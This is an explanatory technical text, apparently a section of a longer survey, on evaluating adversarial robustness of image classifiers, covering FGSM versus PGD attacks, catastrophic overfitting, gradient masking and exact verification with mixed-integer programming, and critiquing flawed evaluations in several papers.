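The FGSM-trained networks would have ranked first by a wide margin if FGSM had been the only attack tested. They were more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones because they had overfitted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM makes, and PGD reduced their accuracy to zero. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports the same outcome for another wide residual network, with 84.89% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

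Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results give mixed support to their claim that capacity is crucial for robustness. Widening the PGD-trained network cut its final loss on attacked training images from 1.11 to 0.0218. Little of this improvement carried over to test images, where accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

The 3.5% accuracy that the wide network kept after clean training probably does not reflect robustness. Mądry and colleagues made seven-step PGD images on one cleanly trained wide network and tested them on a second, independently trained copy, which classified 0.0% of them correctly.

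At the same ε, the best CIFAR-10 networks now reach about 74%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a top figure of 75.28% under AutoAttack, but the RobustBench leaderboard lists that network at 73.10% after a stronger attack. RobustBench's top-ranked network, at 73.71%, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It is a large network, as wide as the 316-million-parameter network in the same study but with more layers, and it was trained on 300 million synthetic images.

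### More steps and more restarts

Mądry and colleagues attacked their largest PGD-trained MNIST network, at ε = 0.3, with increasing effort.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

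Accuracy fell with every increase in attack effort and was still falling in the last row, so 89.3% is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Twenty restarts of the 40-step attack lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, twice as much as raising the number of steps from 40 to 100.

FGSM lowered this network's accuracy by 3.2 points, about a third of the 9.5-point drop under the strongest PGD attack. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, FGSM lowered accuracy by 31.2 points (to 56.1%), about three quarters of the 41.5-point drop under 20-step PGD (to 45.8%). The difference in ε probably explains much of this contrast. The first network's ε of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 used on CIFAR-10, and FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, which is a poorer guide over a longer distance.

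Mądry and colleagues also varied ε without retraining the networks. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined smoothly as ε grew, but the MNIST network's dropped sharply just above 0.3, the value used in training. They found a likely reason in the MNIST network's first layer, where only 3 of the 32 filters had any effect, and each of those had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter multiplies a pixel by a constant α, subtracts another constant β, and outputs zero if the result is negative. If β/α is above 0.3, raising a blank pixel from 0 to 0.3 doesn't change the filter's output, but raising it past β/α does.

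This trick suits MNIST because most pixels are near 0 or 1, and it needs very few filters. It also makes the half-accuracy strength of a PGD-trained MNIST network depend heavily on the ε used in training. But the filters aren't enough by themselves. When Mądry and colleagues built this and other features of the robust network into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

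### Do different starting points find equally bad images?

If restarts keep finding new failures, they might all be missing an image with a much higher loss. Mądry and colleagues examined this by comparing PGD's final losses. In 20 runs from random points around the same image, the loss rose quickly, levelled off after a few steps and ended at similar values, especially on CIFAR-10. They then ran PGD on five images from each dataset, with 100,000 random starts per image. The final losses for each image were again close together, with no outliers, for both cleanly trained and PGD-trained networks.

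The runs ended at different altered images, which were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. The loss dipped between any two of them but stayed well above its value at a random point. The box thus seems to contain many separate maxima of similar height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher maxima, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

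The experiment with 100,000 random starts covers only ten images. For each image, finding no outlier implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 random starts lead to one. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, there could still be a much higher maximum that almost no start reaches.

Similar losses also don't guarantee the same label. When the two most likely classes have almost equal probabilities, a tiny difference in loss decides which one the network predicts. This may be why restarts lowered MNIST accuracy by 2.8 points even though the losses clustered.

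Later tests on PGD-trained MNIST networks went against the conjecture. At ε = 0.4, Liu and colleagues measured an error rate of 10.9% under 100-step PGD and 15.2% under a version that also uses only gradients but adjusts its step size automatically. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, raised the error rate to 19.6%. On their CIFAR-10 networks, Square Attack found fewer errors than PGD.

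## Networks that withstand FGSM and fail under PGD

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on FGSM images. It classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but none of the PGD images, although both attacks used the same ε and targeted the same weights.

### What a gap between the two attacks measures

Lower accuracy under PGD than under FGSM means that the gradient changes sign for some pixels within ε of the original image, so the loss is not linear there. If every sign stayed the same throughout the box of permitted changes, PGD would push each pixel in the same direction at every step and, given enough steps, reach the same corner that FGSM reaches in one.

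Some curvature in the loss is normal with ten classes, even if the scores are exactly linear in the input. The gradient weights the rival classes by their probabilities, and these change as the input changes. Even the cleanly trained ResNets in the last section kept far more accuracy under FGSM than under PGD. FGSM-trained networks differ in that their FGSM accuracy is close to or above their clean accuracy, while their PGD accuracy is near zero.

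Two measures of the bending are useful. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, divided the loss FGSM reaches by the loss a strong many-step attack reaches. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, used gradient alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the box, averaged over images. It is 1 if the loss is linear in the box and about 0 if the two gradients are nearly at right angles, so that FGSM's gradient is almost useless a short distance from the image.

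### What FGSM training rewards

Adversarial training with FGSM lowers the loss on FGSM images. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that it can do this either by making the network robust or by curving the loss surface near each image so that FGSM produces harmless changes. The second outcome is possible because the same weights determine both the classifier and the attack.

They tested this on MNIST at ε = 0.3, with several CNNs and a dense network of four 300-unit layers. They computed the training attack from the network's predicted class so that the attacked images wouldn't contain information about the true label. The table shows their error rates as accuracies. The "random step" attack uses part of ε for a random move and the rest for an FGSM step. The last column gives the lowest accuracy on FGSM images made with five other networks trained on clean images.

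| Network | FGSM loss ÷ many-step loss: clean training | The same after FGSM training | Accuracy after FGSM training: FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | FGSM images from other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 2 convolutional layers | 17% | 0% | 97.8% | 85.2% | 89.3% |
| CNN, 2 convolutional layers, tanh | 25% | 0% | 96.3% | 82.9% | 70.7% |
| CNN, 3 convolutional layers | 23% | 1% | 95.7% | 59.4% | 82.1% |
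| The same, with input dropout | 25% | 8% | 88.4% | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| Dense | 49% | 16% | 74.5% | 52.5% | 67.9% |

Taking a small random step before computing the gradient exposed many more failures in four of the five networks, without requiring extra gradient computations. The exception had input dropout, which blanks a random fifth of the pixels during training and so varies the attacked images. The dense network stayed closest to linear, and Tramèr and colleagues think this made it less prone to the problem. This difference means that FGSM exaggerates the advantage of some CNNs over the dense network. The three-layer CNN without dropout leads it by 21 points under plain FGSM, but by 7 when the attack starts with a random step.

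Adding the random step to the training attack didn't solve the problem. The first CNN in the table was trained this way for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). Its accuracy was above 90% on the attack used in training but 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

Training partly on attacked images made on a separate, fixed network worked better against transferred images. The first CNN's accuracy under its own FGSM attack fell from 97.8% to 93.0%, but its lowest accuracy across twelve attacks made on other networks rose from 89.2% to 93.4%. This supports the explanation, since a network's weights can't weaken an attack computed on another network.

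### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that FGSM training can produce robust networks after all if each attack starts from a random point in the box. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% |
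| FGSM, training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the failure, since it differs by 0.14 points between the first and third rows. The early-stopping row shows that FGSM training produces some robustness before destroying it. Wong and colleagues called this failure catastrophic overfitting.

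Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed the same type of network through training. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM, so FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD.

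Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helped by varying the attacked images, which otherwise all lie at corners of the box, but variety wasn't the important part. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with PGD but moved every attacked image to a corner, it reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, against 50.48% after ordinary PGD training.

They argued instead that the random start shortens the change. If a pixel starts at a random offset between −ε and ε, moves by α and returns to the permitted range, its root-mean-square change is

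√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With a random start and ε = 8/255, the typical change to a pixel is 6.5/255 for a step of 8/255 and 7.1/255 for a step of 10/255. A step of 16/255 always reaches the edge of the allowed range, so the change is the full 8/255, and the collapse returned at that step size. Smaller changes stay closer to the original image, where the linear estimate of the loss is more accurate. FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with the full 8/255 step, all with early stopping.

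The random start postpones the collapse under PGD but does not prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but that accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a different account: the random start helps a network recover from a collapse. The researchers trained with plain FGSM but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered each time and stayed robust, whereas training with a random start alone failed after about 15,000 batches. The two accounts are compatible, since smaller perturbations could make collapses rarer while the random start could help the network recover from those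 that still occur.

### One convolutional layer is enough

Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a small, shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a CNN with one convolutional layer of four 3×3 filters, followed by ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) and a dense output layer. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 10/255.

Around epoch 6, accuracy under PGD dropped suddenly while accuracy under FGSM rose, and the loss under PGD grew about tenfold. They published this network's accuracies only as curves, so the only exact figures from before and after the collapse are those given above for the 18-layer network. Because this network was small, they could trace the collapse to a single filter.

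That filter had become a variant of a Laplace filter, which compares a pixel with its neighbours and is very sensitive to noise. A simple version multiplies the centre pixel by 8 and each of its eight neighbours by −1. It outputs 0 on a patch with uniform brightness 0.5, but an attacker with ε = 10/255 can raise the output to 16ε, or 0.63. A filter that averages the nine pixels outputs 0.5 on the same patch, and the attacker can change that by at most 0.04.

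On clean images the trained filter's output was negative at most positions, so ReLU turned it off there. Small random noise turned it on at nearly half of them. Positions that are off contribute nothing to the gradient, so the noise replaced most of the gradient. If all positions have output weights of the same size, the alignment for one filter is

(positions on in both images) ÷ √(positions on before × positions on after)

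Suppose 2 of 100 positions are on before the noise and 50 are on after it, with 1 in common. The alignment is then 1 ÷ √(2 × 50) = 0.1. In the actual network, the alignment after the collapse was 0.08, and setting this one filter to zero raised it to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

FGSM training works at first because networks start out nearly linear within the perturbation box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that, for a one-layer CNN with random initial weights and many filters, the alignment between input gradients within the box is at least 0.5. The collapse under PGD happens only after training builds a noise-sensitive filter and increases its weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't identify which filters were responsible in the deep network.

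They also tested whether low alignment causes the collapse by penalizing low alignment in the training loss. With the penalty, FGSM training at ε = 16/255 reached 28.88% accuracy under PGD. Without the penalty, it reached 0.00%, whether or not it used a random start. Ten-step PGD training reached 33.24%. Two-step PGD training averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points over five runs, so a second gradient step doesn't reliably prevent the collapse.

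More recently, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it changes every pixel by the same amount, and most of the change then goes to pixels whose gradients carry little information.

### How gradients become too small to use

In catastrophic overfitting, one form of gradient masking, the gradient is large enough to use but points FGSM in the wrong direction. In another form, the gradient becomes too small for an attack to use, and ordinary training can cause this without adversarial images.

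With scores z₁ to z₁₀ and true class y, the cross-entropy loss is

L = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)) − z_y

Its derivative with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For a wrong class k this is pₖ, and for the true class it is p_y − 1. The gradient with respect to the pixels is the same blend as for the ten-class linear classifier, with the gradients of the scores in place of the weights:

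∇ₓL = (sum over k ≠ y of pₖ∇zₖ) − (1 − p_y)∇z_y

As the network becomes more confident, every coefficient shrinks towards zero. If the true class leads all nine others by 10, then 1 − p_y is about 0.0004. If it leads by 20, then 1 − p_y is about 0.00000002, and rounding starts to matter.

1. In single precision, the usual 32-bit number format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.00000006 less than 1. At a lead of 20 the computer therefore stores p_y as exactly 1. The true class's term disappears from the gradient, and the remaining terms may have different signs from the full sum.
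2. At a lead of about 104 the other nine probabilities also round to zero, and so does the whole gradient.
3. In half precision (16 bits) this happens at a lead of about 17. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained in half precision but ran their attacks in single precision, because half precision can make a network look more robust than it is.

When the gradient is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, so FGSM returns the original image for any ε and PGD stays at its random start. An attacker can avoid this by dividing all the scores by a constant before computing the loss, which doesn't change the predicted label, or by using the difference between two scores as the loss.

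Saturated units shrink the gradient further. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(a), which is 1 at a = 0 but only 0.00018 at a = 5. The sigmoid's slope is never above 0.25. Carlini and colleagues list saturating units among the ways designers accidentally mask gradients. If every unit shrank the gradient by the same factor, its signs would not change, but units saturate to different degrees, so the few unsaturated ones dominate the result. Tanh doesn't always make FGSM fail, though. The attack reduced the cleanly trained tanh network of Tramèr and colleagues to 18.2% accuracy.

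The damage each problem does depends on whether the attack uses only the signs of the gradient. An unsigned attack, such as the form of PGD in some experiments described later, moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient.

| Problem | Signed step | Unsigned step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient small but accurate | No effect | Moves too little |
| True class's probability rounds to 1 | Some pixels may move the wrong way | Same, and moves too little |
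| Some units saturated | Some pixels may move the wrong way | Same, and moves too little |
| Whole gradient rounds to zero | Doesn't move | Doesn't move |
| Loss bends within ε | Misleads FGSM, and PGD less | Misleads a single step, and many steps less |

A network with a zero gradient can still be robust. Tramèr and colleagues rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 before passing it to a cleanly trained CNN. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but much of the protection it gave was real. In an average image, only 6% of the pixels lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and these are the only ones that an attacker with ε = 0.3 can make round differently. Under a white-box attack with many steps, the error rate was at most 11.4%.

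### Sanity tests

Carlini and colleagues write that FGSM was never meant as a strong attack and should not be the only one in an evaluation. They also advise against testing a network only with the attack used to train it. Besides the checks described earlier, such as doubling the number of steps and watching for accuracy that rises with ε, they recommend the following.

- **Many steps against one.** PGD should succeed more often than FGSM. If it doesn't, the experimenter should plot the loss after each step for a single image. The loss should mostly rise, and if it doesn't, smaller steps may help.
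- **White-box against black-box.** An attack that uses the network's own gradients should beat transferred images, random search and attacks that use no gradients. The FGSM-trained tanh network fails this test, with 96.3% accuracy under its own FGSM attack and 70.7% on transferred images. So do the PGD-trained MNIST networks of Liu and colleagues, on which Square Attack found more errors than PGD.
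- **No limit on ε.** An attack that may change the pixels by any amount should bring accuracy down to zero.
- **Image by image.** Images that only the weaker of two attacks breaks deserve a closer look, because the stronger attack should have broken them too.

They suggest running random search with a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images. They warn that an ineffective defence could pass every test on their list.

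### Dense networks at 88% with ε = 1.5

In *A study on the deviations in performance of FNNs and CNNs*, Shree, Mathew and Chowdhary (2022) trained dense networks and CNNs on clean MNIST images and attacked them with FGSM. They concluded that dense networks are much more robust. The table gives some of their results.

| ε | Dense, 32 units | Dense, 256 units | Dense, 256 and 32 units | CNN, 3 convolutional layers | CNN, 8 convolutional layers |
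|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39.11% | 88.69% | 94.02% | 94.50% | 96.47% |
| 0.3 | 25.21% | 87.03% | 87.66% | 37.50% | 79.11% |
| 0.5 | 23.44% | 88.97% | 91.35% | 14.50% | 65.15% |
| 1 | 18.80% | 88.61% | 89.47% | 16.39% | 40.38% |
| 1.5 | 17.57% | 88.87% | 89.37% | 15.24% | 38.08% |
| 16 | 21.23% | 86.20% | 91.74% | 19.17% | 16.73% |

True robust accuracy on MNIST can't exceed about 11% for ε ≥ 0.5, by the grey-image argument. The attack therefore failed on the 256-unit network, which kept 88.87% accuracy at ε = 1.5, and on the eight-layer CNN, which kept 65.15% at ε = 0.5. Accuracy also rises with ε in several places, for example from 87.66% to 91.35% in the two-layer dense network.

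The rows from ε = 1 onwards also look inconsistent. If FGSM clips pixels to between 0 and 1, any ε of 1 or more sends every pixel with a nonzero gradient to 0 or 1, so ε = 1 and ε = 16 give identical images. Shree and colleagues noticed that the images look the same above ε = 1, yet the eight-layer CNN's accuracy falls from 40.38% to 16.73% over that range. A fixed network would have the same accuracy on identical images, so either they didn't clip the pixels or something other than ε changed between rows.

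The paper doesn't state which network's gradients produced the images. If one network supplied the images for all the others, most of the columns measure how well attacks transfer between networks and are weak evidence of each network's own robustness.

If the attack images for each network were made from its own gradients, vanishing gradients are a plausible cause of the resistance to FGSM. Shree and colleagues describe applying ReLU after every layer and softmax after the last. If that includes the output layer, every negative score becomes zero and passes back no gradient. When all nine wrong classes have negative scores, only the true class's term remains in the gradient. In single precision, that term rounds to zero once the true class's score is about 20 above the others, and FGSM then could not change the image at any ε.

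This would explain why the 256-unit network loses 7.5 points from its clean accuracy of 96.20% by ε = 0.1 and almost nothing afterwards. The experimenters could check it by counting the images whose gradient is exactly zero. The three-layer CNN's decline up to ε = 0.5 looks normal, but it can't be compared with the dense networks' results without an attack that works on them.

### A table in which PGD does less damage than FGSM

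In *Neural Architecture Dilation for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Li, Yang and colleagues used an automatic search to add layers to existing networks and make them more robust. For MNIST they started from an 18-layer residual network and tested two versions, one with a limit on computation during the search. The third attack in the table, MI-FGSM, repeats FGSM in small steps with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. MNIST-M is a version of MNIST with the digits blended into colour photographs.

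| Images | Search | FGSM | MI-FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Limited cost | 98.19% | 98.11% | 98.90% |
| MNIST | No limit | 98.27% | 98.25% | 98.97% |
| MNIST-M | Limited cost | 92.50% | 92.31% | 91.79% |
| MNIST-M | No limit | 93.47% | 93.04% | 92.62% |

On MNIST the networks are more accurate under 40-step PGD than under FGSM. The extra steps should reach a higher loss, and if they don't, the attack needs adjusting. Li and colleagues suggest that MNIST is so simple that 40 steps cause overfitting, but the steps can't cause overfitting because the weights are fixed during a test.

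Higher accuracy under PGD than under FGSM would be normal if the images came from another network. PGD fits its changes closely to the network it attacks, so they often transfer less well to other networks than FGSM's do. Li and colleagues report such a case on CIFAR-10, where their PGD-trained wide network scored 83.99% under FGSM and 84.56% under 20-step PGD on images made with a separate, cleanly trained network. However, they label that test as black-box and don't label the MNIST results that way.

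If the MNIST attacks were white-box and covered all 10,000 test images, FGSM fooled the network in the first row on at least 71 images that PGD did not. The PGD settings are probably the reason. The paper gives neither ε nor the step size for MNIST, and steps that are too short would make PGD weaker than FGSM. With ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.005, for example, PGD could move a pixel by only 0.2 from its starting point, while FGSM moves it by the full 0.3. Masked gradients are an unlikely reason, because MI-FGSM also takes many gradient steps and did slightly more damage than FGSM.

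MI-FGSM lowered the first network's accuracy to 98.11%, which is a better estimate of its robust accuracy than 98.90%. Counting an image as an error if any of the three attacks succeeded on it might lower the estimate further.

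## Exact robustness of small networks, and how much PGD misses

When PGD finds no adversarial example for an image, either none exists within the permitted changes or PGD missed it. For small networks, a complete verifier can determine which, given enough time, by finding a permitted change that causes an error or proving that none exists. If it finishes on every test image, the results give the network's true robust accuracy on the test set. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) built such a verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* and were the first to compute this figure for MNIST classifiers under a per-pixel bound.

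### A ReLU network as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Most of a network fits this form directly, because dense layers, convolutions and average pooling compute weighted sums, as does batch normalisation once training is over. The limit of ε on the change to each pixel is a pair of linear constraints. ReLU takes extra work to encode because its graph bends at zero.

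Write v for the sum that enters a unit, h = max(v, 0) for its output, and l and u for lower and upper limits on v across the box of permitted images. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and h = v. If u is at most 0, it is always off and h = 0. A unit with l below 0 and u above 0 is unstable, and Tjeng and colleagues give it a switch a that must equal 0 or 1. Four constraints then reproduce ReLU exactly:

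| Constraint | With a = 0 | With a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 |
| h ≥ v | h ≥ v | h ≥ v |
| h ≤ u·a | h ≤ 0 | h ≤ u |
| h ≤ v − l(1 − a) | h ≤ v − l | h ≤ v |
| **Together** | h = 0 and v ≤ 0 | h = v and v ≥ 0 |

Max-pooling works similarly, with one switch for each value in the block and a rule that exactly one switch is on.

This encoding can't represent tanh exactly, because tanh is curved and no finite set of straight pieces reproduces it. Straight lines could bound the curve from above and below, but the program would then allow outputs that the network never produces, so an error it found might not be real.

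The solver starts by letting every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that is quick to solve. If the result is inconclusive, it fixes one switch at 0 and then at 1 and solves both versions, repeating with more switches as needed. With n unstable units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, so before solving, the verifier tightens l and u to show that as many units as possible are stable.

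### An example with two units

Consider an invented network with one input pixel, two classes and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 0.45 − x′)

h₂ = max(0, x′ − 0.45)

margin = 0.5 − 4h₁ − h₂

The original pixel is 0.5, where the margin is 0.45 and the prediction is right. With ε = 0.2 the attacker can choose any x′ from 0.3 to 0.7. The sum entering unit 1 then ranges from −0.25 to 0.15 and the sum entering unit 2 from −0.15 to 0.25, so both units are unstable. The program minimises the margin subject to these constraints:

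- **Pixel:** 0.3 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.7
- **Unit 1:** h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ 0.45 − x′, h₁ ≤ 0.15a₁, h₁ ≤ 0.45 − x′ + 0.25(1 − a₁)
- **Unit 2:** h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x′ − 0.45, h₂ ≤ 0.25a₂, h₂ ≤ x′ − 0.45 + 0.15(1 − a₂)

| a₁ | a₂ | Possible x′ | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 only | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 only | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.25, at x′ = 0.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 to 0.45 | −0.10, at x′ = 0.30 |

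The lowest margin is negative, so the image is not robust. FGSM misses the error because, at the pixel's original value of 0.5, the margin falls as the pixel gets brighter. FGSM therefore moves the pixel to 0.70, where the prediction is still right. PGD with small steps finds the error only if its random start lands below 0.45, which happens 37.5% of the time.

At ε = 0.15 the lowest margin is 0.10, so the image is robust. A faster method might bound each unit separately. Since h₁ can reach 0.10 and h₂ can reach 0.20, it would give a lower bound of −0.10 on the margin, which is never reached because the two units are never on together. Such a method, called an incomplete verifier, can prove some images robust but leaves others undecided.

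### Which networks the verifier solved

Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on dense networks, CNNs and one residual network, using 8 processors and a limit of 20 minutes per image. The small CNN has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a dense layer of 100 units. The large one has four convolutional layers of 32 to 64 filters and two dense layers of 512 units. "Certified" training lowers a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of PGD's estimate of that loss.

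| Images | Network | Training | ε | Clean error | Error found by PGD | Proven error | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dense, 200 and 200 units | PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | **9.74%** | 3.7 |
| MNIST | Dense, 500 units | Certified | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 312.4 |
| MNIST | Small CNN | PGD | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 135.7 |
| MNIST | Small CNN | Certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | **4.38%** | 3.5 |
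| MNIST | Small CNN | Certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | **10.68%** | 7.3 |
| MNIST | Small CNN | Certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | **25.79%** | 5.1 |
| MNIST | Small CNN | Certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | **48.98%** | 5.1 |
| MNIST | Large CNN | Certified | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 46.3 |
| MNIST | Large CNN | Certified | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small CNN | Certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 22.4 |
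| CIFAR-10 | Residual network | Certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 15.2 |

A single bold figure means that the verifier reached a definite result for every test image, as it did for five MNIST networks (one dense and four convolutional). It left some images unresolved for both CIFAR-10 networks, but the proven lower and upper bounds are less than 0.4 points apart. The table includes no dense CIFAR-10 network and no network trained only on clean images.

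Verification time per image depends less on a network's size than on how many of its units are unstable. At ε = 0.1, the small CNN with certified training has on average 121 unstable units out of 4,804, and verification takes 3.5 seconds. After PGD training, the same architecture has 546 unstable units, and verification takes 136 seconds. The dense network with 500 units is far smaller, but 298 of its units are unstable, and it takes the longest to verify.

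Tjeng and colleagues then removed small weights from that dense network, setting 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the output layer's to zero. Verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the upper limit on adversarial error fell from 30.81% to 18.26%. Clean error rose by only 0.04 points. The new limits apply only to the pruned network, whose proven lower limit was slightly higher than the original's.

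### The images that PGD missed

For the five solved networks, the table lists the exact number of vulnerable images, which the network classifies correctly as given but misclassifies after some permitted change. The last column is the share of these for which PGD found no such change.

| Network | ε | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 200 and 200 units | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
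| Small CNN | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| Small CNN | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| Small CNN | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| Small CNN | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

At ε = 0.1, PGD overstates robust accuracy by less than one percentage point, but only because few images are vulnerable. At ε = 0.4, it overstates robust accuracy by almost 10 points.

Tjeng and colleagues also computed the exact minimal adversarial distance of each vulnerable image for the four small CNNs with certified training. PGD with one random start nearly always succeeded when this distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached ε. An image whose distance is just under ε has few misclassified points in its box, and probably few starting points that lead to them. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that its adversarial examples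 lie just inside ε, which would make it look robust under PGD when it isn't.

### Attack distances against exact distances

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within ε of an image is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network. They also measured how close ordinary attacks come to the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, using networks small enough for that distance to be computed.

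The 18 trained networks had 1,922 to 79,510 parameters. Each dataset had three architectures, and each architecture was trained on clean images, with PGD, and with PGD plus extra terms that make verification easier. The largest architecture was a dense MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and the other five were tiny CNNs. Clean accuracy was modest, at 84% to 96% on MNIST and 32% to 56% on CIFAR-10.

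They ran seven attacks on about 2,250 test images per dataset, kept the nearest adversarial example for each image, and used it to speed up Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, which they ran for up to two hours per image. The whole process took about 45,000 processor-core hours. The table shows how much each attack's mean distance exceeded the exact mean.

| Attack | MNIST: excess distance | CIFAR-10: excess distance | MNIST: within 1/255 of exact | CIFAR-10: within 1/255 of exact |
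|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all seven | 4% | 2% | 80% | 98% |
| PGD | 11% | 19% | 52% | 77% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 6% | 44% | 95% |
| FGSM | 44% | 32% | 28% | 69% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% | 1% | 2% |

PGD ran for up to 5,000 steps at each ε tested, far more than in most experiments. With 200 steps, it overestimated the minimum adversarial perturbation by 16% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10. FGSM's overestimate is much smaller than the two- to threefold difference from DeepFool that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported, which supports the view that their comparison exaggerated FGSM's error. DeepFool's estimate was also 22% too high on MNIST.

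These figures may make the attacks look more effective than they are. Marro and Lombardi left out the images on which the verifier didn't reach an exact answer, an average of 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, and attacks may also do worse on those. They also measured the distance to any change of label, so an image that the network already misclassifies doesn't count as zero.

The size of the error also depends on the architecture. After clean training, the best of seven attacks overestimated the mean distance by 1.5% for the dense MNIST network and by 3.4% and 4.5% for the two small CNNs. After PGD training, the figures were 2.5%, 4.3% and 8.8%. A comparison based on attacks alone would therefore have slightly favoured the CNNs. Within each network, a straight line predicted the exact distance from the attack's distance almost perfectly. An experimenter could compute exact distances for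 enough images to fit such a line, then use it to correct the attack's results.

### Where PGD was far too optimistic

The average errors above are moderate, but PGD can be wrong about nearly every image. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, found such a case in a small MNIST CNN from a public challenge by Mądry and colleagues, who had trained it with PGD against changes limited at each pixel. Croce and colleagues instead limited the Euclidean length of the whole change.

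A ReLU network is exactly linear within each region where no unit switches on or off, so finding the nearest adversarial example inside one region is easy. Their attack does this, then picks a random point near the best example so far, solves the region around that point, and repeats for up to 500 regions from each of five starting points. There are far too many regions to check them all, so the result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

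| Maximum Euclidean length | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Region-by-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 3.2% |
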